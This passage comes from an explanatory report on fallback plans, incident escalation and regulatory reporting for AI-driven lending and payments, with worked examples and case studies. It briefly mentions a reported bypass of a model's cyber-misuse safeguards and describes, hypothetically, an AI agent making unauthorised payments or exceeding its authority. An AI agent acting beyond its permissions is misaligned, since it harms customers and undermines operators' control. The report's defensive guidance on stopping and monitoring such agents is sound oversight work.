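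The lender should decide in advance what will trigger a stop, since managers under pressure to keep lending may otherwise wait for more evidence. A changed decision on a test application could justify stopping at once. A jump in refusals for one bank's customers justifies a narrower stop, because the fault wrongly refuses about 42 people an hour, while shutting down the whole model would delay 1,200. For instant payments, the firm should stop on weaker evidence because it may never recover the money.

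#### PayPal's fraud filter

PayPal collects money from customers' bank accounts by direct debit, and its security system is supposed to filter out fraudulent debits first. In August 2025 the filter apparently failed, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report cited in it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe*. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reports that the problem began late one week. German banks flagged millions of suspicious debits and halted payments the following Monday, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. PayPal described the problem only as a temporary service interruption.

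If the newspaper is right, the filter was down and payments went through without it, which engineers call failing open. An operator who checked only whether payments were going through would have seen nothing wrong. A better alarm would track how many debits the filter blocks, since a filter that usually blocks many and suddenly blocks almost none has probably failed. The same alarm would suit an AI fraud filter.

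The banks had to choose a fallback quickly, and they chose differently. Meyer relays in The Register that some stopped all PayPal transactions. Business Recorder gives two estimates of the value: more than €10 billion, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and between hundreds of millions and billions, according to a banking source who spoke to Reuters. Savings bank customers noticed the disruption for several hours, and merchants received money from legitimate debits late. To spare merchants that delay, the banks would have needed their own way to separate legitimate debits from forged ones, but they had been relying on PayPal for much of that work.

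### One hour without the model

If the lender's model is down for one hour, 1,200 applications arrive and seven reviewers can decide 70 of them. The other 1,130 are waiting when the model comes back. Normal referrals leave the reviewers room for only ten extra cases an hour, so deciding them all by hand would take about 113 working hours, or 14 eight-hour days.

The lender can avoid most of that work if it trusts the restored model to score the waiting applications. The model would decide about 95% of them almost at once and refer the rest to human reviewers.

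| Length of outage | Applications left undecided | Time to clear them by hand | Referrals if the model scores them later | Time to clear those referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 283 | 28 hours | 14 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 hour | 1,130 | 113 hours | 57 | 5.7 hours |
| 8 hours | 9,040 | 904 hours | 452 | 45 hours |

During a short outage, the lender should usually hold applications until the model is back. Manual work matters most when the model can't return soon or the lender no longer trusts it.

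The lender would need at least 120 reviewers to replace the model entirely, at six minutes a case. That estimate is probably too high, because six minutes is the time for the difficult applications that the model refers. If the routine ones took only two minutes each, the lender would still need 44 people reviewing at once, with no time to spare.

A badly designed referral rule can make an outage worse. If the lender refers every application whose bank statement the software can't read, and the statement reader fails completely, all 1,200 applications an hour go to seven reviewers. The lender should cap automatic referrals and hold applications above the cap in a separate list, so that the ordinary queue keeps working.

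### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Speed at the lender | Main error it risks | Customers it harms most |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier model | Up to 1,200 an hour | Outdated scores, and any fault in data that both models use | People whose circumstances the old model judges badly |
| A simple scorecard or fixed rules | Up to 1,200 an hour, but with many unclear cases | Refusing unusual but sound applicants | The self-employed and people with short credit histories |
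| Deciding only urgent cases | About 70 an hour | Misjudging who is urgent | People who don't know that they can ask for priority |
| Holding cases | None until the system returns | Letting the expiry default decide | Anyone who needs money soon, and payees |
| Closing intake | None | Turning away sound applicants | New applicants, or everyone who needs to pay |

An earlier model is the easiest replacement if the lender has kept it in working order, but it won't help if the fault is in the data. An earlier model that receives the plumber's income as £3,100 instead of £31,000 will probably refuse her too, so the lender has to find out which part of the system failed before switching to it.

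A scorecard adds up points for a few facts, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. Staff can check its arithmetic by hand, and it needs no outside AI supplier. But it will leave more applications undecided than a good model would. Suppose it can clearly decide 70% of applications. That leaves 360 an hour for reviewers, who can handle only 70 an hour. The lender must either hold the other 290 or let the scorecard decide more applications automatically and accept more mistakes. The scorecard's decisions are still automated, so customers' right to ask for a person also applies to them.

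Deciding only urgent cases makes the best use of scarce reviewers, but the lender needs a fair way to tell which cases are urgent. A form could ask applicants when they need the money and why, though some will exaggerate. Staff should also consider customers they already know to be vulnerable.

Holding is safest when a decision can wait a day, but it works poorly for instant payments. A one-hour outage would outlast the half-hour daytime limit for Pix, and the expiry default would then apply to every held payment. A payment firm might release small payments to recipients the customer has paid before and hold the rest for as long as the rules allow.

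Closing intake keeps the backlog from growing and is often better than accepting applications that nobody will read. A bank should be much more reluctant to stop payments than to stop taking loan applications, because a loan applicant can try another lender, while a shopper whose only bank card stops working may have no alternative.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

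The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). The article also cites a source who claimed that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute that evening. One request succeeded just before 9:58 pm, and the next failed a minute later. A firm that relied on the model would have had less than five hours to prepare, even if it had learned of the order immediately.

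The effect of losing access to Fable 5 depended on how a customer used it. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new chat sessions moved to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but requests sent to Fable 5 through the developer platform stopped working. An employee using chat could therefore continue with another model, while an automated process would have stopped until someone changed its settings. Anthropic's other models kept working.

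The recorded effect on finance was small, probably because the models were so new. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase belonged to a group testing Mythos's ability to find software weaknesses, but names no bank whose customer decisions were affected. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) argues that few if any European companies could have built a business around such new models. The case is good evidence of how fast a supplier can withdraw a model, but it provides little evidence of the damage to a bank that has used one for a year.

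Such a bank could face a longer disruption. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days, and later on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose the invented lender used a withdrawn model to read bank statements, and its replacement had lower confidence on unusual ones, raising the referral rate from 5% to 7%. The system would keep working, but reviewers would get 84 cases an hour and could close only 70. Over the 12 weekdays between the suspension and the return, the backlog would grow by about 1,340 cases.

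A model may behave differently when it returns after being withdrawn. Anthropic added a stricter safety filter to Fable 5. The filter flags harmless coding requests more often and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A loan queue would seldom trigger a filter aimed at cyberattacks, but the bank's programmers might. Firms should test a returned model as if it were new and log which model answered each request.

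A bank can also lose access to a model in only one location. American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* relays a report that the bank cut off its Hong Kong employees' access in June 2026 over licensing terms, two months after Goldman Sachs took a similar step. In that situation, a firm with reviewers in several countries would need to know which cases it may lawfully move elsewhere.

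Some firms don't know which models they depend on, because the models are built into suppliers' products. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises firms to record which models their suppliers' tools contain and ask whether those suppliers have tested their own fallbacks. Forrester also notes that models behave differently, so a plan to switch between them requires engineering work. A contract with a second supplier doesn't help much if the firm hasn't tested that supplier's model on its own cases.

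### The switch, from stop to repair

Suppose the update that misreads one bank's statements goes live at 9:00, and the lender has no alarm for individual banks. At 14:00 a reviewer sees two contested refusals with the same mistake. By then the fault has affected about 300 applications. The model would have refused about 90 of them anyway, so roughly 210 people have received a wrong refusal.

The duty manager should be able to stop the affected decisions without anyone's approval, and she should record the time and the reason. She stops automatic decisions only for that bank's customers. That leaves 60 applications an hour without a decision, and the reviewers have time for ten of them. They take the urgent ones first, then the oldest. The lender holds the rest and tells those applicants about the delay.

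Cases already in progress need different treatment according to how far they have gone:

- If the model has refused an application but the customer doesn't know yet, the lender holds the message.
- If a case is waiting for a reviewer, the screen hides the faulty score and shows the original statement.
- If the model has approved a loan but the lender hasn't paid it out, someone checks the figures before the money leaves.
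- If the customer already has the money, the lender leaves the loan in place and checks whether she can afford the repayments.

Stopping an AI agent takes an extra step because the agent may be halfway through a task. For example, it might have cancelled a customer's old payment but not yet set up the new one. The operator has to withdraw the agent's permission to act, list the unfinished tasks, and have a person complete or reverse each one. US regulators are asking banks what limits they put on agents and how they would shut them down, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026).

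Before restarting the system, the lender runs the corrected software on the affected applications without sending out results. Reviewers compare a random sample of 60 with the original statements. If they find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, which may be enough for a limited restart but not to stop checking. The lender might let the system decide a tenth of that bank's applications for an hour, then all of them. Someone who isn't responsible for lending volumes should approve the restart.

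The lender should also release held cases gradually. After a one-hour outage of the whole model, scoring all 1,130 applications at once would add about 57 referrals to the queue, and new applicants would wait behind them. Releasing about 200 applications an hour would produce ten referrals an hour, which would use all the reviewers' spare capacity. Applications that the model can decide alone would wait longer, so the lender may prefer to score everything immediately and spread out only the referrals.

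To find the wrong decisions, the lender needs a log that links each application to the software version and the figures it used. It can then rerun all 300 applications and compare the results. It should contact the roughly 210 people it wrongly refused without waiting for complaints, since many will have assumed the refusal was correct. Some may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, so a new offer won't fully repair the harm. The lender must also correct any record of the refusal that it shared with others.

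### Job cuts and the people a fallback needs

A fallback that depends on people works only if enough of them are available and still know the work. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot sorts incoming calls. The bank expected it to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls rose, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

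The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union was in a dispute with the bank, so it had an interest in making the shortage look severe. But Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, reports that in August the bank reversed the decision on the 45 roles and conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank let staff keep their roles, move to other work or leave voluntarily.

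The published forecast looks weak even on its own terms. If the 45 roles were full-time and staff spent 70% of a 38-hour week on calls, they would spend about 1,200 hours a week on calls in total. Losing 2,000 calls would free that much time only if each call took 36 minutes. The bank may have had other, unpublished reasons for the cuts.

This case involves a bad forecast of workload, not a breakdown of the voice bot. It still matters for fallback because the bank found its mistake within weeks, when most of the staff were presumably still there. If it had found the mistake a year later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited.

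Other banks expect larger cuts. In January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated from a survey of technology executives that global banks would cut as many as 200,000 jobs over three to five years, with back-office and operations staff among the most exposed. Those teams include many of the people who could take over if a system failed.

Skill can fade even when the staff remain. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who mostly watch a machine lose practice at the task they must perform when it fails. A 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres found that after AI came into routine use, doctors working without it detected growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational and medical, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a loan reviewer's judgement would decline. Reviewers at the invented lender have a related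 problem, because they see only difficult applications with a score attached and may never have decided a routine one without a score.

Banks still have a reasonable case for making the savings. The same Bloomberg Intelligence research estimated that AI could raise banks' pre-tax profits in 2027 by 12 to 17%, and some of the savings could reach customers through cheaper loans. Keeping a full manual workforce on standby would also cost far more than most outages. At the staffing costs used earlier, 44 reviewers on duty would cost the invented lender about £3.1 million a year, while the full cost of all its automated decisions is about £1.6 million.

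A small trained reserve is much cheaper. Suppose ten employees in other departments each spend one day a month reviewing loans. At £25 an hour, that costs about £24,000 a year, and some of it pays for reviews the lender needs anyway. In an emergency they would raise capacity from 70 cases an hour to 170, and the team could clear the 1,130 applications from a one-hour outage in about ten hours instead of 113. The employees' usual work would have to wait, so their managers must agree in advance. A bank that wants to cut jobs could reasonably do so after choosing and testing this reserve.

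### UK and EU continuity rules

Since March 2025, UK banks, insurers, payment firms and some other large financial firms have had to stay within their "impact tolerances" during severe but plausible disruptions. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to an important business service that a firm can accept before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. The firm sets one for each such service, always with a time limit and sometimes with other measures. For example, a bank might decide that customers must be able to make payments again within 24 hours.

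The rule applies to the service rather than the software, so a bank can meet it with a fallback while its AI system is still broken. A time limit is much less useful when the system is running but making wrong decisions. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refused 210 people with no downtime. A firm that relies on automated decisions should therefore add a second limit, such as the number of customers it may wrongly refuse or block before it stops the system.

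The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to have continuity and recovery plans for their technology and test them at least once a year. They also need tested exit plans for outside services that support critical or important functions. Libnanews' *Banks* explains that these companies must keep a register of their technology contracts, and that a bank remains responsible for its own continuity even when European authorities oversee the supplier directly.

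An exit plan that assumes months of notice wouldn't have helped when Fable 5 was suspended. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described the suspension as an abrupt cut-off for Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud suppliers, including whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier stops service. Constantin says supervisors are asking eurozone banks to map where they use AI, including through suppliers, so that they can switch it off and restart it safely.

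Banks have reason to expect hard questions, because the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). That figure covers technology in general and doesn't show how many banks lack an AI fallback. Income Magazine's *BCE* reports an ECB finding that about a third of cyber incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and September 2026 began with outside suppliers, while most major incidents had little impact.

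British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, using backup systems completely independent of the main ones. OKdiario's *El BCE aumenta la presión sobre los bancos* (2026) notes that these are expensive and that the UK plans no new requirement. Such backups would help after a cyberattack, but one with a copy of a faulty model will make the same wrong decisions.

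The hypothetical lender might fall outside both sets of rules if it is fairly small and isn't a bank. The OCC's framework also calls for American national banks to have tested fallbacks. A lender outside all of these rules would still have to handle 1,130 waiting applicants after an hour's outage.

### A realistic drill

In many drills, the system has obviously stopped working and the team knows about the exercise in advance. These drills test whether staff can follow the plan, but not whether anyone would notice a fault. To test that, the lender could introduce a fault into a copy of the live system, such as a dropped digit in one bank's statements, and time how long staff take to find it. If nobody finds it within a day, the lender knows that its alarms don't work.

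A second exercise could start at 17:21 on a Friday, when staff receive a message that the supplier has withdrawn its model and can't say when it will return. Staff would have to find every process that uses the model, switch to the replacement and run the weekend's applications through it. The exercise would measure the replacement's referral rate and how many of its decisions differ from the usual system's. Staff can first run the replacement alongside the usual system without affecting customers, since a live test of an unproven replacement could wrongly refuse real applicants.

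The lender can test a short hold on live applications with fairly little disruption. Switching the model off for 15 minutes would leave about 283 applications waiting and later add 14 referrals to the queue, which the reviewers could absorb in an hour and a half. The lender should choose an ordinary weekday, warn applicants that decisions may take longer, and cancel the test if the queue is already long.

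Staff also need practice. Each reviewer and reserve member could decide ten routine applications a month without seeing the score, including some planted cases. The duty manager should sometimes be away during a drill, so that her deputy has to decide whether to stop the model. Because a team can switch off a model in minutes without knowing which customers it has harmed, the drill should continue until staff have released the held cases, found the wrong decisions and drafted the letters to customers.

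## Who must be told of an incident, and how quickly?

Staff who have practised stopping a model still need to find out when it is wrong. Often one reviewer finds one bad refusal, and nobody treats it as an incident until someone realises that other customers have the same problem. The firm then has to tell the people who can stop the system and repair the harm, and sometimes a regulator. The shortest regulatory reporting deadlines are four hours, but regulators wrote most of these rules for outages, cyberattacks and data leaks, so a model that keeps running but makes wrong decisions may not trigger any of them.

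### How single cases become an incident

Suppose the invented lender buys the software that reads applicants' bank statements, and an update makes the software treat weekly wages as monthly ones. A warehouse worker who earns £480 a week, or about £2,080 a month, now appears to earn £480 a month. About 50 of the lender's 1,200 applicants an hour are paid weekly. The model used to refuse 15 of those 50 and now refuses 45, 30 of them wrongly. Total refusals rise from 360 an hour to 390, which is hard to tell from chance variation.

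If 1 in 20 of these people contest the refusal, the seven reviewers get about 12 such cases in an eight-hour day, an average of fewer than two each. Each reviewer could correct the income figure, approve the loan and assume the error was a one-off.

The lender therefore needs one incident coordinator to compare cases across the whole team. She needs access to the case files and to the reasons reviewers record for their overrides. A reason such as "income wrong" is too vague to help her much. A useful fault report includes the figure the model used, the figure in the document, and any details other applicants might share, such as their bank, employer or pay frequency.

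She can also set an alarm on the daily number of overrides made for the same reason. Suppose reviewers normally correct two wrong income figures a day. An alarm at six would go off by chance about one day in 60. An alarm at four would catch a fault sooner but also go off by chance about one day in seven, and staff might start to ignore it. The alarm is only a backup, because a single good report can be enough to prompt a check. If a reviewer writes that the software read a weekly wage as monthly, the coordinator can check within minutes whether refusals of weekly-paid applicants have jumped.

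#### Complaints, monitoring and suppliers' notices

Complaints staff and reviewers often use different categories, so nobody adds complaints and overrides together. If an alarm is set to go off at six cases, three complaints and three overrides about misread wages would trigger it only if they were counted together. A simple fix is for both teams to use the same list of causes.

Model monitoring doesn't depend on customers reporting problems, but it works only for the groups the lender tracks. An alarm that groups applicants by bank would probably miss this fault, because weekly-paid applicants use many banks. If the lender counted refusals by pay frequency, it would see 45 refusals of weekly-paid applicants in the first hour instead of the usual 15.

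Suppliers sometimes know about a change before the firm sees its effects. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether contracts should require advance notice of material changes to models, according to the National Law Review. The notice also has to reach someone who understands it. An email about "improved handling of pay periods" won't help if only the purchasing manager receives it. More broadly, over 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026).

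### Rating the incident and finding the right people

The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) includes a three-level severity scale. An incident is low if the relevant teams can handle it, medium if the firm activates its crisis arrangements, and high if its most senior crisis managers take over. The scale measures the firm's response more than the harm to customers. A lender could rate a fault low because two teams fixed it, even if hundreds of people lost a loan.

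The lender should therefore also record how many people the fault affects, how badly, whether the harm can be undone, and whether the fault is still going on. A single payment of £20,000 that an agent sends to the wrong account may deserve a faster response than 300 delayed loan decisions.

The table lists a suggested route for each type of failure. The time limits are illustrative. They run from the first report to the first decision, which is whether to stop the system.

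| Failure | First recipient | Who can stop the system | Specialists needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer harm, such as wrong refusals | Incident coordinator | Lending duty manager | Model engineer, complaints lead | 1 hour |
| Discrimination | Compliance officer | Lending duty manager | Equality lawyer, statistician | 1 hour; first comparison of groups within a working day |
| Fraud loss | Fraud team leader on duty | The same team leader | Investigators, payments staff, contacts at receiving banks | 15 minutes |
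| Privacy breach | Data protection officer | Security duty manager | Security engineer, privacy lawyer | 1 hour |
| Outage | Technology duty manager | Already stopped; she chooses the fallback | Engineers, supplier's support desk, customer service | 15 minutes |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Operator on shift | The same operator | Agent's engineer, security, manager of the affected process | 5 minutes |

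The time limits are shortest for incidents that involve moving money. An operator who suspects that an agent is making unauthorised payments should be able to withdraw its access without anyone's approval. Because the operator may not notice in time, a bank could also use a circuit breaker, which halts the agent automatically once it passes a set limit. Crowell & Moring suggest that banks consider whether they can compare a system's logged actions with its permissions. Software that made this comparison every few minutes could find unauthorised actions that look harmless individually.

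Discrimination is harder to confirm quickly. A reviewer may suspect that the model treats older applicants worse, but testing this takes data and a statistician. The first hour is for saving the evidence and deciding whether the suspicion is serious enough to pause automatic refusals while it is tested.

Many failures fit more than one row. If an agent emails one customer's statements to another, it has exceeded its authority and probably caused a privacy breach. Whoever hears of the incident first should open a single record, copy in the other recipients and work to the shorter time limit. Every role in the table also needs a deputy, since an incident can start while its holder is on holiday.

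### The weekly-pay fault, from first report to closure

| When | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The update goes live | Only the purchasing manager, who received the supplier's notice |
| Monday 15:00 | A reviewer approves the warehouse worker's loan and reports the misread wage | Nobody yet; the report sits in the coordinator's inbox |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The sixth override for a wrong income figure sets off the alarm | Incident coordinator |
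| Tuesday 11:30 | The duty manager stops automatic decisions for weekly-paid applicants | Reviewers and customer service |
| Tuesday 12:30 | The coordinator rates the severity | Supplier, complaints lead, compliance officer, head of lending |
| Tuesday 16:00 | The compliance officer decides which regulators to tell and records her reasons | Any regulator she has chosen |
| Wednesday | Engineers save a copy of the faulty version, then rerun the affected applications on a corrected one | Reviewers, who check a sample |
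| Thursday | The lender writes to everyone it wrongly refused | Customers, and any agency that holds a record of the refusal |
| Following Monday | Automatic decisions resume in full | Everyone told earlier |
| Four weeks later | The coordinator completes the review | Senior managers |

At 11:00 on Tuesday, the coordinator sees that most of the six applicants are paid weekly, but she doesn't know why the software is misreading their wages. It is clearly better for the duty manager to stop these decisions before engineers find the cause. If he waited three hours for them to find it, about 90 more people would get a wrong refusal, whereas stopping on a suspicion that turned out to be false would delay 150 applications by up to three hours.

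By 11:30 the fault has lasted ten and a half working hours and affected 525 applications. The model refused about 472 of them and would normally have refused about 158, so roughly 315 people were wrongly refused. Only about 16 of them are likely to contest the decision, so the lender has to find the others in its logs.

The compliance officer also needs to know whether weekly-paid applicants are disproportionately women or members of an ethnic minority. If they are, the refusals could amount to indirect discrimination, even though weekly pay isn't itself a characteristic that equality law protects. The lender may not hold data on ethnicity, in which case she can't check that part and should record the gap.

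The FCA distinguishes a resolved incident from a closed one. The lender can call the incident resolved on the following Monday, when the immediate impact is over and the service is back to an acceptable standard. It can close the incident only after reviewing what happened and fixing the remaining weaknesses.

Leaving the report unread probably caused the most harmful delay. If the coordinator had opened it and the duty manager had stopped the decisions by 16:00 on Monday, about 105 fewer people would have been refused. The review should also look at why the supplier's notice went to purchasing and why the lender's test applications contained no weekly wages. The lender can then set a one-hour limit for reading fault reports, send suppliers' notices to the coordinator, and add weekly, fortnightly and four-weekly wages to its tests.

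### Apple Card: disputes that never reached the bank

Reports can also get lost between two firms. Apple and Goldman Sachs Bank USA launched the Apple Card credit card in August 2019. Goldman lent the money and agreed to investigate disputed purchases, which customers reported on screens Apple designed. A customer tapped "Report an Issue" in the iPhone's Wallet app, filled in a short form and sent a prefilled message. Apple was then supposed to pass the dispute to Goldman.

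In June 2020, Apple added a second form for some kinds of dispute. Customers received a link to it under the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction." According to the CFPB's October 2024 order against Apple, when customers left this form unfinished, Apple did not send their disputes to Goldman. This happened to tens of thousands of disputes up to at least July 2021. Neither company contacted these customers again or investigated their disputes, and neither had made clear that disputes would not be investigated unless customers finished the form.

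The card agreement and monthly statements told customers that they could contact Goldman through Messages, so a customer's first message could count as formal notice of a billing error and start the legal deadlines, even if Goldman's staff never saw the dispute. Some customers waited a long time for their money, and Goldman reported some of them to credit agencies over the disputed sums.

MacRumors' *Apple Responds After Being Fined Alongside Goldman Sachs for 'Apple Card Failures'* (2024) relays the CFPB's statement that the fault persisted even after Goldman alerted Apple. Goldman knew about the missing disputes but couldn't change the form, so its warning needed to reach someone at Apple who could.

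Goldman also mishandled disputes, so a working handover would not have been enough by itself. According to the CFPB's order against Goldman, the bank sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 decision letters late or not at all between August 2019 and at least December 2021. Four days before the launch, a presentation to Goldman's board described the disputes system as "not fully ready", though it also reported no significant impediments to launching. The bank had a strong reason not to wait, because Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused.

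Apple paid a $25 million penalty, and the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million in redress. These sums also cover misleading marketing of instalment plans, so they don't measure the cost of the lost disputes alone. Neither company admitted or denied the findings, and both said they had already worked to help affected customers, according to ABC News' *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million*. In September 2025 the CFPB terminated the order against Apple and waived any alleged non-compliance with it, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*. The account of how the disputes went missing is still useful.

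#### Handing over a case without losing it

A chatbot that collects details before it alerts staff can lose cases in the same way, although the CFPB did not attribute the lost disputes to AI. A customer might type "I didn't make this payment", then close the window to look for his statement when the chatbot asks for the date, amount and shop. If the software creates a case only after the last answer, the bank has received a fraud report that no employee will read.

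The bank should open the case at the customer's first sentence and mark it as incomplete. Staff can then ask for the missing details. The bank should also give him a reference number and tell him plainly whether a person now has his case.

The sender should remain responsible for a case until the receiver confirms it has arrived. Both sides also need to compare their counts. If a chatbot marks 200 conversations a day for staff and staff open only 184, someone has to find the other 16 that day. Two firms can do the same with their dispute logs if the sender counts every first message, not only the completed forms. If Apple had counted only completed forms, its figures could have matched Goldman's while the other disputes went missing.

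The CFPB ordered Apple to test any material change to how it handled these disputes before introducing it. A good test includes customers who stop halfway, since designers tend to test only the case where customers complete every step. A contract between two firms should also name a person at each firm who can change or switch off the faulty step, and set a time limit for responding to a warning.

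The Goldman order also contains an unusual expiry default. If the bank fails to acknowledge a billing error notice within the legal period, normally 30 days, it must credit the customer with the full disputed amount. This protects customers only if somebody notices the missed deadline, so the two firms would still need to compare their counts.

### Reporting to regulators

The table lists the main external duties and shows how each might apply to the weekly-pay fault if the lender were a firm that the rule covers.

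| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Would the weekly-pay fault count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for EU banks, payment firms and others | A major incident involving the firm's technology | Initial report within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial one; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one | Possibly |
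| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system; for many financial firms, only a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days; 2 days for a widespread infringement | Only if it led to unlawful discrimination or a similar breach |
| GDPR and its UK version | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Probably not |
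| US banking agencies' notification rule | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts a bank's services or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | Probably not |
| UK incident rules, from 18 March 2027 | An operational incident that risks intolerable harm to consumers, or threatens the firm or the markets | 24 hours after the firm determines that it meets a threshold; 4 hours after detection for payment firms | Probably not at this size |

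When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how many hours it allows. Suppose a bank detects a payments failure at 10:00 on Monday and decides at 15:00 that it is major. Under DORA, its initial report is due at 19:00. Under the new UK rules for payment firms, the report would have been due at 14:00, an hour before the bank made that decision. A limit that runs from the decision gives staff time to check the facts, but it also gives firms an incentive to delay the decision. The FCA found that many firms had been reporting incidents several days after detecting them.

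One incident can trigger several reporting deadlines, because the UK regime will run alongside data protection law and, for firms subject to it, DORA, as Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026) points out. The coordinator should record separately when the fault began, when someone first reported it, when the firm understood it and when the firm classified it.

#### The UK rules and the weekly-pay fault

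The FCA's definition of an operational incident includes events that disrupt a firm's operations and affect the "integrity" of customers' data, even without an outage. In one of the FCA's examples, an employee uploads an incorrect payments file, and the firm's systems keep running but send money to the wrong places. Recording a weekly wage as a monthly one could plausibly meet the definition too.

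The harder test is whether the fault risks "intolerable" harm from which consumers can't easily recover. About 315 people lost a small loan for a few days, and most could probably recover once the lender wrote to them. The answer might change if the fault had lasted for months, or if it had overstated applicants' incomes instead. Software that read monthly wages as weekly would make every applicant's income look more than four times its true size, and the lender could approve hundreds of loans that people couldn't repay.

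If the incident did meet the threshold, the lender would only have to file one short report because, according to the law firm TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules*, consumer credit firms are in the "standard" group. Banks and payment firms have to update their reports as the incident develops and complete them within 30 working days of resolving it, or 60 in exceptional cases.

Below the threshold, the lender still has to consider the FCA's Principle 11, which already applies. It requires a firm to tell the regulator, through its usual supervisory contact, anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. A fault that wrongly refused 315 people and may have involved discrimination seems worth a phone call. The principle sets no fixed deadline in hours.

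During the consultation, about 43% of the 65 respondents to the question on thresholds disagreed with the FCA's proposals. Some wanted numerical limits, because firms might judge the same incident differently. The FCA refused, since one set of numbers would have to fit firms of very different sizes. Its approach suits faulty decisions better than a test of downtime would, but also makes it easier for a firm to persuade itself that harm was tolerable. The lender can reduce that risk by writing down its own limits in advance, for example that it will tell the FCA about any fault that wrongly refuses more than 200 people. The FCA allows such internal limits, but a firm can't use them as its only reason for not reporting.

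#### The other rules

DORA is the hardest to apply. An incident without a malicious intrusion is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two further tests. The fault affected about 4% of applications, below the 10% test for customers. It caused no downtime but lasted more than 24 hours, which passes the test for duration. It could pass a second test if misread wages count as a loss of data integrity, or if the incident cost more than €100,000. These tests apply only if the fault meets DORA's definition of an incident, which requires that it compromise the security of the firm's systems. It is unclear whether a supplier's programming mistake does so.

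Article 73 of the AI Act applies more directly to harmful decisions. The supplier of a high-risk system must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Financial firms that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as those under DORA, report under Article 73 only if the incident infringes fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. A lender that builds its own credit model counts as its supplier.

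The article will probably have little practical effect on lenders before December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules for credit scoring begin to apply. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a firm that uses someone else's system should tell the supplier of a serious incident within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Until the authorities know about the incident, nobody should alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The lender's engineers therefore have good reason to save the faulty version before they repair it, though they can still stop it from making decisions.

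The GDPR's 72-hour reporting limit applies to a security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. A wrong calculation by authorised software probably isn't such a breach, though the lender still has a general duty to keep personal data accurate. But the repair could cause a breach, and so trigger the limit, if the lender mixed up its 315 letters and sent applicants one another's income details. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and restricting it to high-risk breaches, so EU firms should check which text is in force.

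The American rule also covers accidental failures, but the disruption has to be material, for instance because the bank can't serve a material portion of its customers. A fault that affects 4% of applicants for a day and a half would probably not be material. Under the same rule, a company that provides services to a bank must tell the bank as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more.

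A small British lender that isn't a bank may well have no fixed deadline for reporting the weekly-pay fault. The 315 applicants would still need a corrected decision, and their letters shouldn't wait while the compliance officer works out whether the lender must tell a regulator.
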